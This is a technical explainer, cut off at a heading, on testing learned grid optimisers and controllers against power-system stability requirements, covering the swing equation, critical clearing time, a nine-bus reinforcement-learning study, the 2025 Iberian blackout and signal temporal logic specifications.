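# Evaluating learned controllers and optimisers in critical infrastructure against physical stability requirements

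## Learned decision-makers in infrastructure and the physics they must respect

An electric power grid joins generators, lines and loads into a single physical system in which supply must match demand at every instant. Operators keep its currents, voltages and frequency within limits. When the system leaves those limits, protective devices disconnect equipment within seconds, sometimes in a cascade that ends in a blackout. Researchers now train statistical models to take over some decisions from engineers, optimisation software and fixed control circuits. An evaluator must check whether the states such a model selects are within the limits, and whether the system stays stable while moving to those states and after a fault. The same questions apply to water, gas and cooling networks, although their physics differs and they mostly change more slowly. The grid has the most developed stability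 theory of these systems.

### Where a learned component can sit

A learned optimiser proposes setpoints, which specify how many megawatts each generator should produce over the next period and what voltage it should hold. *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)* (Chatzivasileiadis, 2018) gives periods of about five minutes to an hour, and up to several hours for some market offers. The model replaces an optimisation solver or works alongside one, and the power plants' own controls carry out the resulting setpoints.

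A learned agent for switching and dispatch can also change the layout of the grid, either directly or by advising a human operator. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026) trained one on a standard nine-bus test grid (a bus is a node where lines, generators or loads meet). At each step the agent receives the status of every line, the generators' outputs and voltage setpoints, the loads, and how heavily each line and transformer is loaded. It then picks one action: switch a line, shift one generator by up to 50 MW, move one voltage setpoint by up to 5% of its nominal value, or do nothing.

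A learned controller in a feedback loop turns measurements into commands, often many times a second, too fast for a person to step in. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) surveys examples for voltage control and for primary frequency control, the automatic response of generators in the first seconds after an imbalance. Such a controller becomes part of the system's dynamics, so bad tuning can create a new oscillation. A badly chosen setpoint, by contrast, moves the grid to a worse operating point, but the ordinary controls still act there.

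The most common reason for wanting a learned decision-maker is speed. Engineers can write the equations of motion into a conventional optimisation problem, but Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the result is typically tractable only for small systems with simplified models. Training moves the computation ahead of time. Their agents took about 15 hours each to train, after which a decision takes one pass through a neural network. Another reason is uncertainty, because wind, sunshine and demand drift away from the forecast used for planning. The number of controllable devices also keeps growing, and there are already very many switching options without new devices, since a grid with 100 switchable lines has about 10³⁰ on-off patterns.

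### Operating points, power flow and N-1 security

An operating point is the set of voltages, flows and outputs at which the system rests when nothing changes. In an alternating-current (AC) grid the voltage at each bus is a sine wave at 50 or 60 Hz, so two numbers describe it: a magnitude V and an angle δ, which records how far the wave runs ahead of or behind a common reference. Power flows from the bus whose angle leads to the bus whose angle lags. For a line with little resistance, the flow from bus 1 to bus 2 is

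P₁₂ = V₁V₂ sin(δ₁ − δ₂) / x₁₂

where x₁₂ is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Engineers usually express all these quantities "per unit", as fractions of a nominal value. The sine matters a great deal for stability. As the angle difference grows towards 90 degrees, each extra degree carries less extra power, and beyond 90 degrees the flow falls.

Lines also carry reactive power, which flows back and forth between sources and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. It does no net work but largely determines voltage magnitudes. The power flow equations require that, for both active and reactive power, generation minus load at every bus equals what leaves through the lines. A solution of these equations for the whole network is an operating point.

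Many operating points can serve the same demand. Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest one. In the AC form that Chatzivasileiadis writes out, the solver minimises total generation cost subject to

- the power flow equations at every bus,
- minimum and maximum active and reactive output for each generator,
- a permitted band for each voltage magnitude,
- a thermal limit on each line, as a current or as a power,
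- limits on the voltage angles.

Nothing in this list contains a time derivative. *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026) traces the angle limits to stability, but in the problem they are fixed bounds like the others.

The AC problem is nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a solution that is not the cheapest. It is also NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. Many users therefore linearise it. The "DC" version, which has nothing to do with direct current, sets every voltage magnitude to 1 per unit, neglects resistance and replaces the sine of the angle difference with the angle itself. On a line with a reactance of 0.2 per unit and a 10-degree difference, the true flow is 0.868 per unit and the DC estimate is 0.873. At 60 degrees, the true flow is 4.33 and the estimate is 5.24, which is 21% too high. Chatzivasileiadis recommends the approximation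 for lightly loaded systems and warns against relying on it close to the limits. Electricity markets still use it widely, and *Beyond the Neural Fog* (2024) says its speed suits contingency analysis. A learned optimiser that imitates DC solutions will reproduce their error, however well it fits its training data.

A contingency is an unplanned event such as the loss of a line, a transformer or a generator. N-1 security requires that the system stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Under the EU's rules for operating transmission systems, the elements still in service must accommodate the new situation without breaching operational security limits. Papadopoulos and colleagues check N-1 security in the usual way, by removing one line at a time, solving the power flow again and counting the lines and transformers that exceed their thermal rating. Each calculation compares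 the operating points before and after the loss, and assumes that the system gets from one to the other.

### How a generator moves

Most large power stations use synchronous generators, whose rotors turn in step with the grid's frequency. The swing equation is Newton's second law for such a rotor:

(2H/ω₀) · d²δ/dt² = Pₘ − Pₑ − (D/ω₀) · dδ/dt

The angle δ is now the rotor's position relative to a frame that turns at the synchronous speed ω₀. The left side is inertia multiplied by acceleration. The inertia constant H is the energy stored in the spinning rotor divided by the machine's rating, and is typically a few seconds. On the right, Pₘ is the mechanical power the turbine delivers and Pₑ is the electrical power the machine sends into the grid. If Pₘ exceeds Pₑ, the rotor speeds up. In the last term, D represents the combined effects that oppose any deviation from synchronous speed.

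When one machine feeds a much larger grid, its output again follows the line equation, Pₑ = Pₘₐₓ sin δ. This example uses H = 4 seconds, a 50 Hz grid, D = 2, Pₘ = 0.8 and Pₘₐₓ = 1.6 per unit. Input and output balance at δ = 30 degrees. If the rotor moves slightly ahead of this angle, the machine sends out more power than it receives and the rotor slows down, and it speeds up if it falls behind. The rotor therefore swings back and forth around δ = 30 degrees, like a pendulum.

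Linearisation makes this precise. Near the operating point one replaces the sine curve by its tangent and collects the small deviations in angle and speed into a vector x. The equation then takes the form dx/dt = Ax, with a constant matrix A. Its solutions combine terms that grow or shrink as e^(λt), where the numbers λ = σ ± jω are the eigenvalues of A. The real part σ gives the rate of growth or decay, and ω gives the frequency of oscillation. The damping ratio combines them:

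ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²)

In the example, λ = −0.125 ± j7.4. The rotor swings at about 1.2 Hz with a damping ratio of 1.7%, and each swing is about 90% as large as the one before. A positive σ would make ζ negative, and the swings would grow until something tripped. In practice, D can effectively become negative because fast automatic voltage regulators reduce damping, so engineers add control circuits called power system stabilisers to restore it.

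The same procedure works for a whole grid, with a detour. A grid model joins differential equations for machines and controls, dx/dt = f(x, y), with algebraic equations 0 = g(x, y) for the network's power balance, where y contains the bus voltages. This is a differential-algebraic model. If the matrix ∂g/∂y is invertible, one can solve the network equations for small changes in y and substitute them, which gives

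A = ∂f/∂x − (∂f/∂y)(∂g/∂y)⁻¹(∂g/∂x)

A large grid has many oscillation modes, and an evaluator looks first at the one with the lowest damping ratio. The nine-bus study shows how much this ratio can vary between operating points. In the episode where one agent reached its highest damping, it finished at 15.4%, while a policy that acted only on thermal violations finished at 7.8%. By the formula above, an oscillation keeps 38% of its amplitude from one cycle to the next at 15.4% damping, and 61% at 7.8%. After five cycles, under 1% of the original swing remains in the first case and about 9% in the second.

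### Kinds of stability

Engineers define power system stability as the ability to return to an equilibrium after a physical disturbance with practically the whole system intact. Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability*, sort the ways of failing by the physical mechanism involved. For learned components these classes matter most:

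- Rotor-angle stability is the ability of synchronous machines to stay in step with one another, or to fall back into step after a disturbance. It fails within seconds, either through an oscillation that grows or through a rotor angle that runs away without oscillating.
- Frequency stability is the ability to bring the frequency back to a steady value after generation and load fall out of balance. It extends from the first second, when only inertia limits the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF), through the generators' automatic response to a restoration that takes minutes.
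- Voltage stability is the ability to hold voltages near their nominal value at every bus, and it fails when loads draw more power than the network can deliver to them. Stalled motors can cause a collapse within several seconds, while transformers that adjust their ratio step by step, and generators that reach their current limits, can cause one over several minutes.
- Converter-driven stability is the absence of growing interactions between the grid and the control loops of power-electronic converters, the devices that connect wind farms, solar plants and batteries. The slow kind typically oscillates below 10 Hz, and the fast kind at tens to hundreds of hertz and possibly into the kilohertz range.

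The paper adds a fifth class, resonance stability, for cases in which the network exchanges energy periodically with a generator's shaft or windings. Neither this class nor the converter-driven one was in the 2004 classification that the paper revises. Both are also missing from the EU rules, which define "dynamic stability" as covering rotor-angle, frequency and voltage stability. An assessment can therefore satisfy that definition and leave out the class in which a fast learned controller is most likely to cause trouble. The paper's classification also excludes cases where a wrong control setting causes a purely local instability, so an evaluator has to test separately for a badly trained controller that upsets only its own wind farm.

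Converters also affect the older classes of stability. They have no inherent inertial response, so as they displace synchronous generators, frequency changes faster after a loss and controllers have less time to act. Hatziargyriou and colleagues report that converters reduced oscillations in some studies and worsened them in others, depending on the network, the loading and the controls.

A remedy for one kind of instability can cause another. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite the official investigation of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Operators' actions to reduce poorly damped oscillations appear to have contributed to a fast rise in voltage, after which generators disconnected across the peninsula.

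### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

Eigenvalues describe only small deviations. For a large deviation, such as one caused by a short circuit near a power station, the tangent no longer approximates the sine curve. The evaluator then needs to know the region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the system returns to its operating point.

A Lyapunov function is like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. Friction steadily removes the ball's energy, so a ball that starts below the rim, without enough speed to climb over it, must settle at the bottom. We can know this without computing the ball's path. Similarly, a Lyapunov function depends on the system's state and is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else in some region, and decreasing along every trajectory there.

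For the single generator one can write the function down:

E = (H/ω₀)(dδ/dt)² − Pₘ(δ − δ*) + Pₘₐₓ(cos δ* − cos δ)

with δ* = 30 degrees. The first term is kinetic energy and the other two describe the shape of the bowl. Substituting the swing equation gives dE/dt = −(D/ω₀)(dδ/dt)². E falls whenever the rotor's speed differs from synchronous speed, and pauses only at the turning point of each swing. (A standard extension of Lyapunov's theorem covers those pauses.) The rim lies at 150 degrees, where the sine has the same value as at 30 degrees and power balances again, but on the falling side of the curve, so that the slightest push drives the rotor away. There E is about 1.10. Any state inside the bowl with a lower E leads back to 30 degrees. A rotor that passes through 30 degrees can run up to about 1.5 Hz fast and still recover.

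The result guarantees a return only for states with E below 1.10. States above that value may also return, because damping removes energy on the way, but this function cannot be used to determine which ones do. In larger systems, finding any suitable function is hard, and the region proven stable can be much smaller than the true one. Real grids also contain devices that act in jumps, such as capacitor banks that switch on and off. For these, Hatziargyriou and colleagues state the extra condition that the function must not increase during a jump.

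### How the models learn, and what can count as evidence

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that pair an input with a correct answer, such as thousands of load patterns, each paired with the OPF solution a solver found for it. Reinforcement learning improves a decision rule by trial and error in a simulator. The simulator returns a numerical reward after each action, and training makes actions that lead to a higher total reward more likely.

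Neither method enforces a physical limit unless someone builds it in. The reward in the nine-bus study adds 20 times the damping ratio, and subtracts 25 points for each overload in the intact grid and 0.5 for each overload that a single line outage would cause (an N-1 overload). A gain of 2.5 percentage points in damping therefore offsets one N-1 overload. The trained agents rarely made this trade, but the reward allows it, whereas operators treat N-1 security as a requirement.

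Testing can provide evidence that a trained model will behave acceptably. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran five versions of their agent on 500 load sequences that it had not met in training, 50,000 steps in all, and found no operating point with negative damping. If an agent has no failures in 500 independent sequences, its true failure rate is below about 0.6% per sequence with 95% confidence, so a rate of one in 200 is still compatible with the result. This bound holds only for loads that follow the same random process, whose parameters the researchers chose by hand because they had no representative real patterns.

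A proof covers every case in a stated set, including those nobody thought to test. Albustami and colleagues criticise the usual practice of simulating a few contingencies because it lacks this coverage, and they compute an outer bound on all the states that their controlled system can reach. Their method assumes that the system's equations are smooth, that the network equations have a locally unique solution, and that the disturbances and several of their derivatives stay within known bounds. The analysis excludes hard limiters, deadbands (ranges in which a device ignores its input) and discrete switches, although real equipment has all of them and a severe fault is likely to drive some of it into its limiters.

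A simulated test depends on a model as much as a proof does, and it covers fewer cases. The result of either can depend on which model is chosen. Most grid studies describe voltages and currents by slowly varying magnitudes and angles, which suits rotor swings well. Hatziargyriou and colleagues warn that this simplification mostly fails for resonance and for fast converter interactions. A controller could pass every simulation on such a model, and have a valid proof based on it, but still cause an oscillation at several hundred hertz in the field. Tests on physical equipment can reveal that oscillation, but only under the conditions engineers have time to try.

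## Why an operating point can pass every steady-state check and still be unstable

Steady-state verification checks an operating point against fixed limits. It does not account for inertia, the speed of protective relays or the response time of voltage controls, which determine whether the system will still be at that operating point a few seconds after a disturbance. A single generator is enough to illustrate the problem.

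### Two permitted dispatches and one short circuit

Suppose a generator feeds a much larger grid through a reactance of 0.5 per unit, with the voltage at both ends held at 1.0. The line equation gives its output as P = 2.0 sin δ. Its inertia constant is 5 seconds, the grid runs at 50 Hz, and the connection can carry up to 1.6 per unit of current. A learned optimiser might set the output at 0.8, or at 1.4 when this generator is cheaper than the others.

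Both settings keep the current below the rating. The current is the voltage difference between the two ends divided by the reactance, which gives 4 sin(δ/2) here, where δ is the rotor angle. At an output of 0.8, the rotor angle is 23.6 degrees and the current is 0.82. At 1.4, the angle is 44.4 degrees and the current is 1.51, or 94% of the rating.

A short circuit at the generator's terminals cuts the transferred power to zero. The turbine's valves move too slowly to change its mechanical power much in the first tenths of a second, so the rotor accelerates. Protection then removes the fault and leaves the network as it was before. The critical clearing time is the longest the fault can last without the generator losing synchronism.

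The equal-area criterion gives this time without a simulation. Neglecting damping, one multiplies the swing equation by dδ/dt and integrates:

(H/ω₀)(dδ/dt)² = ∫ (Pₘ − Pₑ) dδ

The left side is the rotor's kinetic energy relative to the grid. The right side is an area on a graph of power against angle, between the level line of turbine power Pₘ and the curve of electrical power Pₑ. During the fault Pₑ is zero, so between the starting angle δ₀ and the clearing angle δc the rotor gains a rectangle of size Pₘ(δc − δ₀). After clearing, Pₑ follows the sine curve again, exceeds Pₘ and slows the rotor down. The rotor must stop gaining on the grid before it reaches δᵤ = 180° − δ₀, the rim of the energy bowl. In the limiting case the energy gained equals the energy that the curve can still remove:

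Pₘ(δc − δ₀) = ∫ (Pₘₐₓ sin δ − Pₘ) dδ, taken from δc to δᵤ

With angles in radians, this gives the critical clearing angle:

cos δc = (Pₘ/Pₘₐₓ)(δᵤ − δ₀) − cos δ₀

The acceleration during the fault is constant, so the angle grows with the square of time, and the time needed to reach δc is

t = √( 4H(δc − δ₀) / (ω₀Pₘ) )

| | Output 0.8 | Output 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Current, against a rating of 1.6 | 0.82 | 1.51 |
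| Angle before the fault | 23.6° | 44.4° |
| Critical clearing angle | 89.4° | 66.5° |
| Critical clearing time | 0.30 s | 0.13 s |
| Angle when protection clears after 0.15 s | 39.8° | 72.8° |

If protection takes 0.15 seconds to act, the generator at 0.8 swings out to about 58 degrees and comes back. At 1.4, the rotor has already passed its critical angle by then. It has gained 0.69 units of energy, of which only 0.49 can be removed, so it runs past 135.6 degrees and falls out of step. The higher output makes the rotor start further along the curve, accelerate faster, and have a smaller area left in which to slow down.

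A stability study can be converted into a fixed limit that a learned optimiser could apply like any other bound, but the limit is correct only for the inertia, voltage, network and relay speed that the study assumed. In this example, capping the output at about 1.32, or equivalently the angle at 41 degrees, keeps the critical clearing time just above 0.15 seconds. If the inertia constant were 4 seconds instead of 5, the critical clearing time at an output of 1.32 would fall to 0.135 seconds, with every steady-state quantity unchanged. Someone therefore has to recompute the cap whenever these conditions change, which happens more often now that converters displace rotating machines for part of the day.

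Checking the eigenvalues as well would not have exposed the problem, because both operating points are stable against small disturbances. With the earlier damping coefficient, D = 2, the damping ratio is 1.3% at an output of 0.8 and 1.5% at 1.4, so the point that tolerates the shorter fault is slightly better damped. This happens because the swing frequency falls as the curve flattens, while the rate of decay stays the same. A real machine has a voltage regulator, which usually makes damping worse at high output, but damping and fault tolerance are still separate properties, and an evaluator has to compute both.

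### How damping depends on loading and on single lines

Large grids have slow oscillations, called inter-area modes, in which the generators of one region swing against those of another. Their damping can change a good deal while flows and voltages remain acceptable. Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, computed this damping for a standard four-machine test system whose two halves are joined by a pair of lines. The damping ratio was 4.9% with 85 MW crossing between the halves, 4.4% with 400 MW and 2.4% with 517 MW. Adding two more parallel lines raised damping by less than half a percentage point at the low transfer and by 3.8 points at the high one. An agent that learned the value of a switching action at one load level could therefore misjudge it badly at another.

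The same researchers examined a model of the western North American grid that reproduces the blackout of 10 August 1996. In this model, three lines connect Oregon and California, and the least damped mode has 4.79% damping when all three are in service. Removing either of the first two lines reduces this to about 2%, while removing the third reduces it to −4.08%. Power flows can still balance after the third outage, so a power flow program can find the new operating point, but any small disturbance starts an oscillation that doubles in size roughly every 12 seconds. The oscillation recorded in 1996 grew at a similar average rate, from about 25 MW to 1,600 MW in 70 seconds, although it followed a different series of line losses. A thermal N-1 check does not calculate damping, so it cannot show that the third outage makes the grid unstable while the other two do not.

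Such a sharp drop is not typical of the western grid today. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues simulated the simultaneous loss of two major lines in California, using two snapshots of the grid's actual condition on 2 April 2026. Damping fell from 8.6% to 7.2% in one case and from 7.6% to 6.4% in the other, which leaves a comfortable margin. Four days later, however, workers in the eastern grid disconnected a 500 kV line for maintenance while a neighbouring line was already out of service. Voltages oscillated over a wide area until the disconnected line returned to service. A preliminary analysis suggests that the controllers of nearby solar plants may have become unstable once the local network was weaker.

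A learned optimiser's training data may not include a case like the 1996 outage, and a purely thermal objective would not distinguish such a case from any other.

### The nine-bus study

If agents trained only on thermal limits tend to choose poorly damped operating points, training them on damping as well should help them avoid those points. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this on their nine-bus grid. Earlier agents for whole-grid operation, including those in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, mostly addressed thermal overloads, while earlier work on damping did not enforce thermal limits.

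Papadopoulos and colleagues trained two kinds of agent that differ only in the weight of the damping term in their reward. The combined agents receive this term, while its weight is zero for the thermal-only agents. Both kinds have the same observations, actions, network and learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. The researchers trained five agents of each kind from different random seeds, with 500,000 actions per agent.

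The reward also includes terms for things other than damping and overloads. The agent earns one point at every step for which the power flow equations have a solution. If they have none, the episode ends with a penalty of 10,000 points. The reward deducts 0.02 points per megawatt for shifting a generator and 20 points per unit for changing a voltage setpoint, so the largest permitted change of either kind loses one point. It also deducts 0.5 points for each megawatt by which the slack generator, which covers any remaining power imbalance, exceeds its limits. One percentage point of damping earns 0.2 points per step, so raising damping by that amount for five steps offsets the penalty for the largest voltage change.

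Each episode has 20 steps. The three loads drift at random, and each may jump once by roughly half its nominal value between steps 5 and 12. The average return per episode on the 500 unseen load sequences was as follows.

| Policy | Average return over 500 episodes |
|---|---|
| Combined agents, five seeds | 56.6 to 58.9 |
| Thermal-only agents, five seeds | 51.2 to 53.0 |
| Business as usual | −7.2 |

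The business-as-usual policy acts only when there is a thermal violation. It scores low mainly because the slack generator has to absorb the load changes and leaves its permitted range.

The evaluation scored all policies with the damping term, which partly explains the lower returns of the agents trained without it. The physical results are more informative. Both kinds of agent almost eliminated overloads. The worst average penalty for any seed was 0.05 points for the intact grid, which corresponds to one overload over all 500 episodes, and 0.021 points for single outages, which corresponds to 21. Yet the combined agents finished at markedly higher damping with every seed. An evaluator who looked only at thermal results would have had almost no reason to prefer them.

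However, the thermal-only agents did not drive the grid unstable, although the study explicitly reports no negative damping only for the combined agents. The thermal-only agents' damping reward was positive on average, and the damping they reached depended mostly on how the loads moved, so the study shows that thermal training leaves damping to chance. It gives no example of an agent that met every thermal limit and chose an unstable operating point. The nine-bus system, with the loads used, may be too stable to produce one.

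To test large disturbances, Papadopoulos and colleagues took the final operating points of 20 episodes and simulated a three-phase fault at every high-voltage bus, lengthening it until one rotor moved more than 360 degrees away from the slack generator's. They kept the shortest critical clearing time for each operating point. This time was longer for the combined agent than for business as usual in all 20 episodes. Damping was at least 9.6% with the combined agent, while under business as usual it was at most 8.4%. They also found that operating points with better damping clearly tended to have longer clearing times, though not proportionally.

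The published comparison leaves out the thermal-only agents, so it cannot separate the effect of the damping reward from that of ordinary redispatch. Business as usual never redistributes production, so the slack generator can end up carrying far more than its share. As the single-generator example shows, a heavily loaded machine has a short critical clearing time whatever its damping. Both kinds of trained agent correct this imbalance, so the longer clearing times could come largely from redispatch.

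Voltage is another possible explanation. Unlike the thermal-only agents, the combined agents used voltage setpoints. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that operators would also choose these to improve damping. Raising a generator's voltage raises its whole power curve. In the single-generator example, 5% more voltage at the machine raises the peak from 2.0 to 2.1 and extends the critical clearing time at an output of 1.4 from 0.132 to 0.144 seconds. Higher voltage may therefore improve both damping and clearing time without one causing the other.

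The test system has only three generators, all synchronous, and the researchers describe it as a proof of concept. It contains no converters, although they focus on damping partly because of the oscillations that converters introduce. The loads behave as constant admittances, so when a strained grid's voltage drops, their demand falls with the square of the voltage. Later studies train optimisers directly on dynamic limits, and on larger systems. The nine-bus study adds a controlled comparison, in which removing one term from the reward eliminated most of the improvement in damping.

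### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

The grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). The expert panel that investigated the collapse did not name a learned component among its causes. The case is still relevant because operators successfully treated one kind of instability while voltages stayed within the permitted range throughout, and a different kind caused the collapse about ten minutes later.

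Two oscillations came first. The one from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 Hz, stayed largely within the peninsula. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes it to malfunctioning controls at a photovoltaic plant. The other, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a familiar inter-area mode at about 0.2 Hz in which Iberia swings against eastern Europe. Following a common protocol, Spanish and French operators switched lines back in (ten according to Bialek, eleven according to Venkatasubramanian and colleagues), reduced exports to France and put the direct-current link between the countries into a fixed-power mode. These steps raised damping from near zero to about 6% for the first oscillation and 4% for the second, according to estimates from synchronised measurements.

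These measures raised the voltage by creating a surplus of reactive power. A line's capacitance produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, and its inductance absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of its current. Adding lines increases production and spreads the current across more lines, and lower exports reduce the current further. If the current in a line halves, its absorption falls to a quarter while its production hardly changes. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltages were low during the oscillations.

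According to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, the damping measures were successful and the resulting voltage rise was natural and still within the operational range. The upper limit on Spain's 400 kV network was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kV, so a steady-state check against the Spanish limit at that moment would have found no voltage violation.

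The next minute and a half went as follows:

- From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. They operated at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to active power, so they also absorbed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) less. Voltages rose.
- At 12:32:57 an overvoltage relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 MVAr.
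- At 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and 928 MW more followed in several provinces within two seconds.
- At 12:33:19 the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of continental Europe, and by 12:33:21 all alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened.

According to the slides in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the voltage on the 400 kV side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kV when it tripped, 17 kV below the Spanish limit. The relay measured the voltage on the transformer's other side, which was higher relative to nominal because of the fixed winding ratio. Even near Badajoz, the last readings before the trip were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, still below the limit. The operators' limit applied to different voltages from those the relays acted on, and nobody was monitoring the margin between them closely enough.

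The limits also left out time. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators switched the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only fast automatic devices could have held the voltage down. A check that counts the available reactors would not distinguish a reactor that needs minutes to connect from a converter that reacts in a fraction of a second.

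As the frequency then fell, relays automatically shed load to restore it. This reduced the current in the lines and the absorption of reactive power, so voltages rose further and more generators tripped. The automatic protections may therefore have made the collapse worse even where each device followed its own settings. The panel also found many protection settings that diverged from the requirements.

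Sources differ on how much weight to give the damping measures. Bialek counts overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage control among the direct causes. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists oscillations alongside gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output, generator disconnections and other factors, without naming a single cause. Simulations by Albustami and Taha support a position between the two. They applied only the final minute's fall in renewable output to a 2,000-bus model set up to resemble Spain before the collapse. The first plant tripped after 15 seconds, and the region separated from the rest of the system four seconds later.

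They then changed one condition at a time. Nothing tripped when output did not fall, and no plants tripped when they regulated voltage instead of holding a fixed power factor. Removing the reactive surplus, which partly represented the effect of the reconnected lines, limited the first wave of trips to three plants, but a growing oscillation still separated the region after 40 seconds. The damping measures therefore made the grid more vulnerable but would probably not have caused a blackout in a system with adequate automatic voltage control.

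The model reproduces the mechanism but should not count as a reconstruction. To reach comparable conditions, the researchers added a reactive power surplus of 1.6 gigavolt-amperes reactive and multiplied the impedance of the region's connections by 15. In an earlier, less stressed version, none of 57 simulations ended in separation. In the stressed version, typical transmission voltages were only 1.034 per unit shortly before the first trip, or about 414 kV on a 400 kV network. The researchers also applied single events to this state before the fall in output, using relays with a one-second delay. Of 74 events, 33 caused at least one further plant to trip, and losing any one of 20 of the 26 renewable plants was enough. Nothing tripped without an event, so the state was a valid operating point, but it could not survive many of its N-1 contingencies.

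The voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but Albustami and Taha report that the panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of this rise, even in hindsight. In their dynamic model, the voltage also rose more slowly than it did on the real grid. An evaluator who relied on either kind of model would have overestimated the time available.

A learned agent rewarded for damping could repeat the operators' sequence faster. Reconnecting lines in Spain increased damping and reduced line loading, so it would have scored better on both counts under a reward like the nine-bus one. As a safeguard, the nine-bus agents must keep their voltage setpoints between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. On a 400 kV network the upper bound would be 420 kV, but the Granada transformer tripped at 417.9 kV, below that limit.

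## Writing the stability requirement as a testable property

In the Iberian blackout, the operators' voltage limits applied to different points from those the relays measured, and they did not cover how quickly the voltage could rise. An evaluator has to close such gaps before testing anything, by turning "the system must remain stable" into a property that each run either meets or fails. A complete property fixes six things:

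- the starting states, meaning the operating points, and any deviations from them, at which a run may begin;
- the disturbances, such as the loss of any one generator, with their size, place and duration;
- the measured quantity, including where and over what time window someone measures it;
- the limit;
- the time horizon;
- the model, or the physical equipment, in which the evaluator judges the result.

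A learned optimiser selects the operating points, so the property accounts for it through the starting states. A learned controller acts throughout the run, so the model has to include it.

Albustami and colleagues use a very simple property of this kind, which requires every generator's speed and every bus voltage to stay within a fixed band at all times. They warn that protection may act once the frequency is more than 0.5 Hz from nominal or a voltage leaves the range from 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. Grid rules usually also set time limits, allowing a deep dip for a short while and then requiring a return to a narrower band. A 50 Hz grid that settled permanently at 49.6 Hz would pass the fixed-band test but break most such rules.

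### One property in full

The Australian Energy Market Commission publishes the frequency limits for the country's eastern grid and for Tasmania. With the mainland limits from AEMC's *Frequency operating standard* (2023), a property for the loss of a generator could read as follows:

When any one generating system suddenly disconnects from the interconnected mainland grid, the grid's frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz for the next ten minutes. Its average rate of change over any half second must stay within 1 Hz/s. Within five minutes of the disconnection, the frequency must return to between 49.85 and 50.15 Hz and remain there for another five. The evaluator checks that these limits hold from every operating point the optimiser may select, using a model that includes the generators' controls and their limiters.

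The ten-minute horizon and the five-minute hold are choices made for this example.

Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses such statements in a form that a program can check. *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (2026) traces its origins to linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events, and metric temporal logic, which adds deadlines. STL applies both to measured quantities that vary continuously. With f for the frequency in hertz and time in seconds after the disconnection, the property becomes

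φ = □[0,600] (49.5 ≤ f ≤ 50.5) ∧ □[0,600] (|r| ≤ 1) ∧ ◇[0,300] □[0,300] (49.85 ≤ f ≤ 50.15)

The box □[a,b] means "at every moment from a to b", the diamond ◇[a,b] means "at some moment from a to b", and ∧ means "and". The signal r is the average rate of change of f over the last half second, r(t) = (f(t) − f(t − 0.5)) / 0.5. In the last part, the diamond refers to some moment within the first 300 seconds, and the box after it covers the 300 seconds starting from that moment.

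The formula φ contains only the measured quantity, the limit and the horizon. The other three parts are specified separately. They are the set X₀ of starting states, the set D of disturbances, and the model. For every starting state in X₀ and every disturbance in D, the model's run must satisfy φ. Two evaluators can use the same formula and reach opposite verdicts because they chose different sets.

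The order of the symbols also matters. The standard requires that the frequency not be outside the normal band for more than five minutes. Taken literally, this is □◇[0,300] (49.85 ≤ f ≤ 50.15), which allows the frequency to leave the band repeatedly if each absence is short enough. A slow oscillation that keeps crossing the band would satisfy this formula, but the order ◇□ in the example rules it out.

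STL can also give each run a robustness, a number that is positive when the run passes and negative when it fails. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (Monir, Sadabadi and Soudjani, 2025) sets out the calculation. A single condition's robustness is its distance from the limit. "And" and "always" take the smallest value, and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose the frequency falls to 49.62 Hz, changes by at most 0.7 Hz/s and stays above 49.88 Hz in its best five-minute window. The margins are 0.12 Hz, 0.3 Hz/s and 0.03 Hz, so the robustness is 0.03. Because the margins have different units, one can divide each by its permitted deviation to compare them. This gives 24%, 30% and 20%, so the recovery is still the weakest part. The worst-case violation is the most negative robustness over all the starting states and disturbances in the property.

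Monir and colleagues use robustness to search for the largest disturbance that a grid can withstand while meeting requirements based on the British grid code. One clause in their published formula needs correcting because it sets only an upper limit on the change in frequency from one time step to the next. After a loss of generation the change is negative, so the clause holds however fast the frequency falls. They presumably intended to limit the absolute value. An easy way to find such errors is to test a formula on a few invented runs that should fail.

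### Thresholds in current rules

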